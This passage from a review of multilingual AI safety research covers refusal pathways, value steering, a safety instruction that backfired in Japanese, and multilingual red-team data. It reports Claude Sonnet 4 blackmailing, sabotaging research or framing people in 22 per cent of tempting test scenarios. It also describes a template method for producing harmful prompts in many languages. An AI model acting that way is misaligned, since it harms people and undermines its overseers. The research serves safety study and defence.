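The main results don't include over-refusal, which is a serious gap because the better reply in every training pair is a refusal. The task may also be easier because the models once refused, and deleting a direction doesn't necessarily erase everything the original training taught.

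### Training the connections that languages share

Fine-tuning normally changes a whole model, including parts unrelated to refusal. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to change only the parts involved in refusal. For each language, they looked for neurons (single units within a layer) that contributed strongly to refusing harmful requests but not to ordinary replies. They linked two neurons in neighbouring layers if both tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing one altered the other. They call the linked neurons a safety pathway.

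The pathways for other languages partly overlap with the English one. When the researchers disabled the overlap in Qwen3-8B by setting those neurons to their average values for harmless prompts, the attack success rate on one set of translated requests rose from 32.5 to 91.7 per cent. Disabling the same number of random connections changed the rate by 0.2 percentage points.

The training data consisted of harmful English requests with refusals, plus translations of both. Training updated only the parameters belonging to the English pathway, which made up less than 1 per cent of each model. The table compares attack success rates on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests, after training different parts of the model.

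| Model | Before training | Random pathways | English safety pathway | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.9% | 9.6% | 2.5% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 26.9% | 8.3% | 24.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 9.0% | 5.0% | 8.9% |

In Llama, training an equally small random part of the network produced most of the improvement, so much of it seems to have come from the translated examples. The choice of parameters mattered more in Gemma and Qwen. The size of Qwen's improvement is uncertain, though, because the paper elsewhere gives its rate before training as 15.2 per cent. Different selections of languages can't explain all of the conflicting baselines.

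Refusal also spread to languages without training examples. The researchers left one language at a time out of Gemma's training and tested the model in that language. Across five such languages, the average attack success rate fell from 10.1 to 3.9 per cent. An intended norm has to transfer in this way, because developers cannot collect examples in every language.

Miao and colleagues measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. The refusal rate fell from 0.8 to 0.4 per cent in Gemma and from 6.4 to 4.0 per cent in Llama, but rose from 1.6 to 5.6 per cent in Qwen. They conclude that the method does not make models overly cautious, which is hard to reconcile with the Qwen result. XSTest was written in English, and they published no breakdown by language. The models refused less than 0.6 per cent of multilingual exam questions, but exam questions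 seldom look dangerous. Harmless Swahili questions about medicines or knives would be a better test. Scores in maths and general knowledge changed by at most 1.2 points in Llama and Qwen.

Neither this method nor RefusEU includes a test of local customs. Exam questions would not reveal the kind of loss that Han and colleagues found, so a developer using either method would also need to run something like BLEnD, preferably with the country named.

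### Steering towards one society's values

A developer might instead want a model to express the values of one society. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for twelve "Chinese Social Values", including harmony, patriotism, equality and the rule of law. The paper describes the list as rooted in Chinese culture. It is also the Chinese government's official list of core socialist values, which AI services in China must uphold.

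The researchers took topics from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and had a DeepSeek model write dilemmas with two possible actions, one that upheld a value and one that put something else first. Two annotators filtered the results, leaving 14,400 dilemmas, which the team translated from Chinese into Arabic, English, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. For each value, they computed a direction from the two kinds of action, much as Aziz and colleagues did for harmfulness. While the model was answering, they added a multiple of this direction only in the layers that separated the two kinds of action most. The method changes no parameters, so a developer can switch it on and off.

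Steering raised the probability that Qwen3-8B chose the favoured action by 5.6 percentage points in Chinese, 7.3 in English, 7.9 in Russian and 9.3 in Japanese. Directions computed from the Chinese dilemmas also increased agreement with the favoured actions in all five other languages. General knowledge scores fell by only 0.3 points in science subjects and 0.5 in the humanities.

It is less clear that the models became more Chinese in their values. In the dilemmas, the rejected action often puts short-term or personal gain ahead of a principle. A direction that separates favoured from rejected actions could just represent decency in general, which would explain why it works in every language. Before steering, Qwen3-8B already agreed with the favoured actions more strongly in English than in Chinese. A better test would use dilemmas in which both actions are respectable but Chinese respondents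 choose differently from others.

If the directions do represent one society's values, their transfer is a drawback when a model should follow local norms. Steering would affect responses to a Spanish speaker in Lima and a user in Beijing in the same way, unless the developer applied it according to the user's country. A developer who instead applied it according to the prompt language would again be using language as a proxy for region, but deliberately.

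### A safety instruction with opposite effects

Developers also steer models with written instructions, which take little effort to apply in every language. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports a case in which the same instruction seemed to help in English but do harm in Japanese.

In each simulation, ten copies of a model played residents of a closed facility whose authority figure became increasingly coercive over 15 turns. Some or all of the ten received an instruction to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people. Fukui scored each conversation with an index of "collective pathology", built from counts of keywords and markers:

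index = z(private thoughts) + z(sexual content) − z(protective speech)

With Llama 3.3 70B, giving the instruction to more of the residents lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English and raised it by 0.77 in Japanese (p = 0.038). In a larger study of 16 languages, the index fell in eight and rose or stayed level in the other eight.

The index may exaggerate the reversal. In the 16-language study, the instruction's effect differed between the two groups of languages only for private thoughts, not for sexual content or protective speech. The index detects private thoughts from brackets and asterisks, so a character who thinks "this is wrong" in brackets raises the pathology score. In the first study, the instruction increased protective speech to 1.6 times its usual level in Japanese and 2.4 times in English.

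The Japanese result also did not appear in two other models. In Japanese, the index decreased slightly for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next, but neither change was statistically significant. In English, it decreased for all three models, although Qwen3-Next's decrease was not significant. The instruction was always in English, so the Japanese conversations mixed two languages, unlike the English ones. For the 16-language study, Fukui used machine translations that no native speaker had reviewed. The results are still a reason to test an instruction in each language before relying on it, since the effect in English did not predict the effect in Japanese for at least one model.

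### Reasons instead of cases

Examples can fit more than one rule, as they did in the CoinRun game. Explaining the intended rule might remove the ambiguity. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches at Anthropic. The tests put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it misbehaved in 22 per cent of them.

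The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which an assistant resisted the temptation. Misbehaviour fell only to 15 per cent. They then regenerated the replies with an added instruction that made the assistant discuss the ethics of the situation more often, and removed the instruction before training. Training on these replies cut misbehaviour to about 3 per cent, even though the assistant behaved well in both sets.

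A much smaller dataset worked equally well. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, whereas in the tests the assistant itself is tempted. Training on this advice also led to better results on a broader assessment of conduct than training on close copies of the tests. The quality of the replies was crucial. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution more closely, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent. The rewriting may have improved the replies in several ways, so the gain can't be credited to stated reasons alone.

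These comparisons were between kinds of training data, not languages, but they may bear on the regional problem. "This message would trick someone into giving up a password" is a reason to refuse in Zulu as much as in English, whereas a model trained on English refusals without reasons could learn to associate refusing with English. To test this, a developer could train one copy of a model on bare English refusals and another on English refusals that explain the harm, then compare them in languages absent from the training. A model could also learn from explanations when to adapt, for example that greetings should follow the customs of the place where people meet. Think-as-Locals applies a similar idea to cultural questions by training a reward model to write out local criteria before judging.

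### Collecting data that separates norm from region

Any training method needs data in which the purpose of a request varies independently of its language. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes a way to produce many such examples. A language model removes the words that make an English request harmful and leaves labelled gaps, such as one for an illicit substance. The model then translates this template, which it seldom refuses to do because the harmful words are gone. Finally, it fills the gaps in the new language with harmful terms, harmless terms, or local references such as an extremist group from that country. In an invented example, the template asks for a text message in which an organisation requests something from its customers. Filling the gaps with a bank and a password makes the request fraudulent, while filling them with a library and an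 overdue book makes it harmless, even though the language and most of the wording are the same.

The method yielded more than a million training prompts in 44 languages, and Neuwinger and colleagues report that training on them made models harder to attack and reduced over-refusal. In tests with 200 other harmful requests in up to 60 languages, a model's results in English were a poor guide to its results in other languages. Olmo-3.1-32B answered none of the original English requests harmfully but 13.7 per cent of the translated ones. Llama-3.3-70B answered 13.0 per cent harmfully in English and 5.3 per cent in translation.

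Safety experts who spoke the languages agreed with 91 per cent of the "harmful" labels they checked but only 65 per cent of the "harmless" ones. When they rejected a "harmless" label, it was often because the softened request still seemed dangerous. A model trained to help with every request labelled harmless could learn to answer some it should refuse.

For local norms, the training pairs have to teach the model to respond to place. A developer could build them from the prompts used to test for a regional proxy. Some pairs would set the same greeting question in different countries, and others would translate a question while keeping the country and the advice the same.

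The choice of raters matters as much as the choice of texts. A developer could pool the prompts from all regions, assign each one at random to raters from several regions, and record where the raters live, so that the raters' regions are independent of the prompts they judge. With two raters from each of five regions, every prompt would need ten judgements, where many datasets have one. Collecting ten judgements for only a random tenth of the prompts would raise the total number of judgements by 90 per cent. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment with adjustable confounding, mixing in a tenth of mismatched prompts was enough to recover much of the lost accuracy.

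Language limits random assignment, since most people in Lyon can't judge a reply in Hindi. Translating the reply lets them take part but may change its politeness or force. Bilingual raters avoid that problem, but they are often more educated than their neighbours and more familiar with the other culture, so their judgements may understate regional disagreement. A developer could use both methods and check whether they lead to the same conclusions.

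Random assignment across regions works for questions about fraud, but it would make advice about greetings worse, because raters in Chicago would be guessing how to greet an elder in Korea. For prompts like these, the developer should draw raters at random from people who know the society the prompt is about, and give the reward model the country along with the text. Someone therefore has to separate the two kinds of prompt before rating begins. They can't do this by checking whether regions disagree, because the data would show the same pattern whether raters in one country tolerated a fake bank message or preferred a different greeting.
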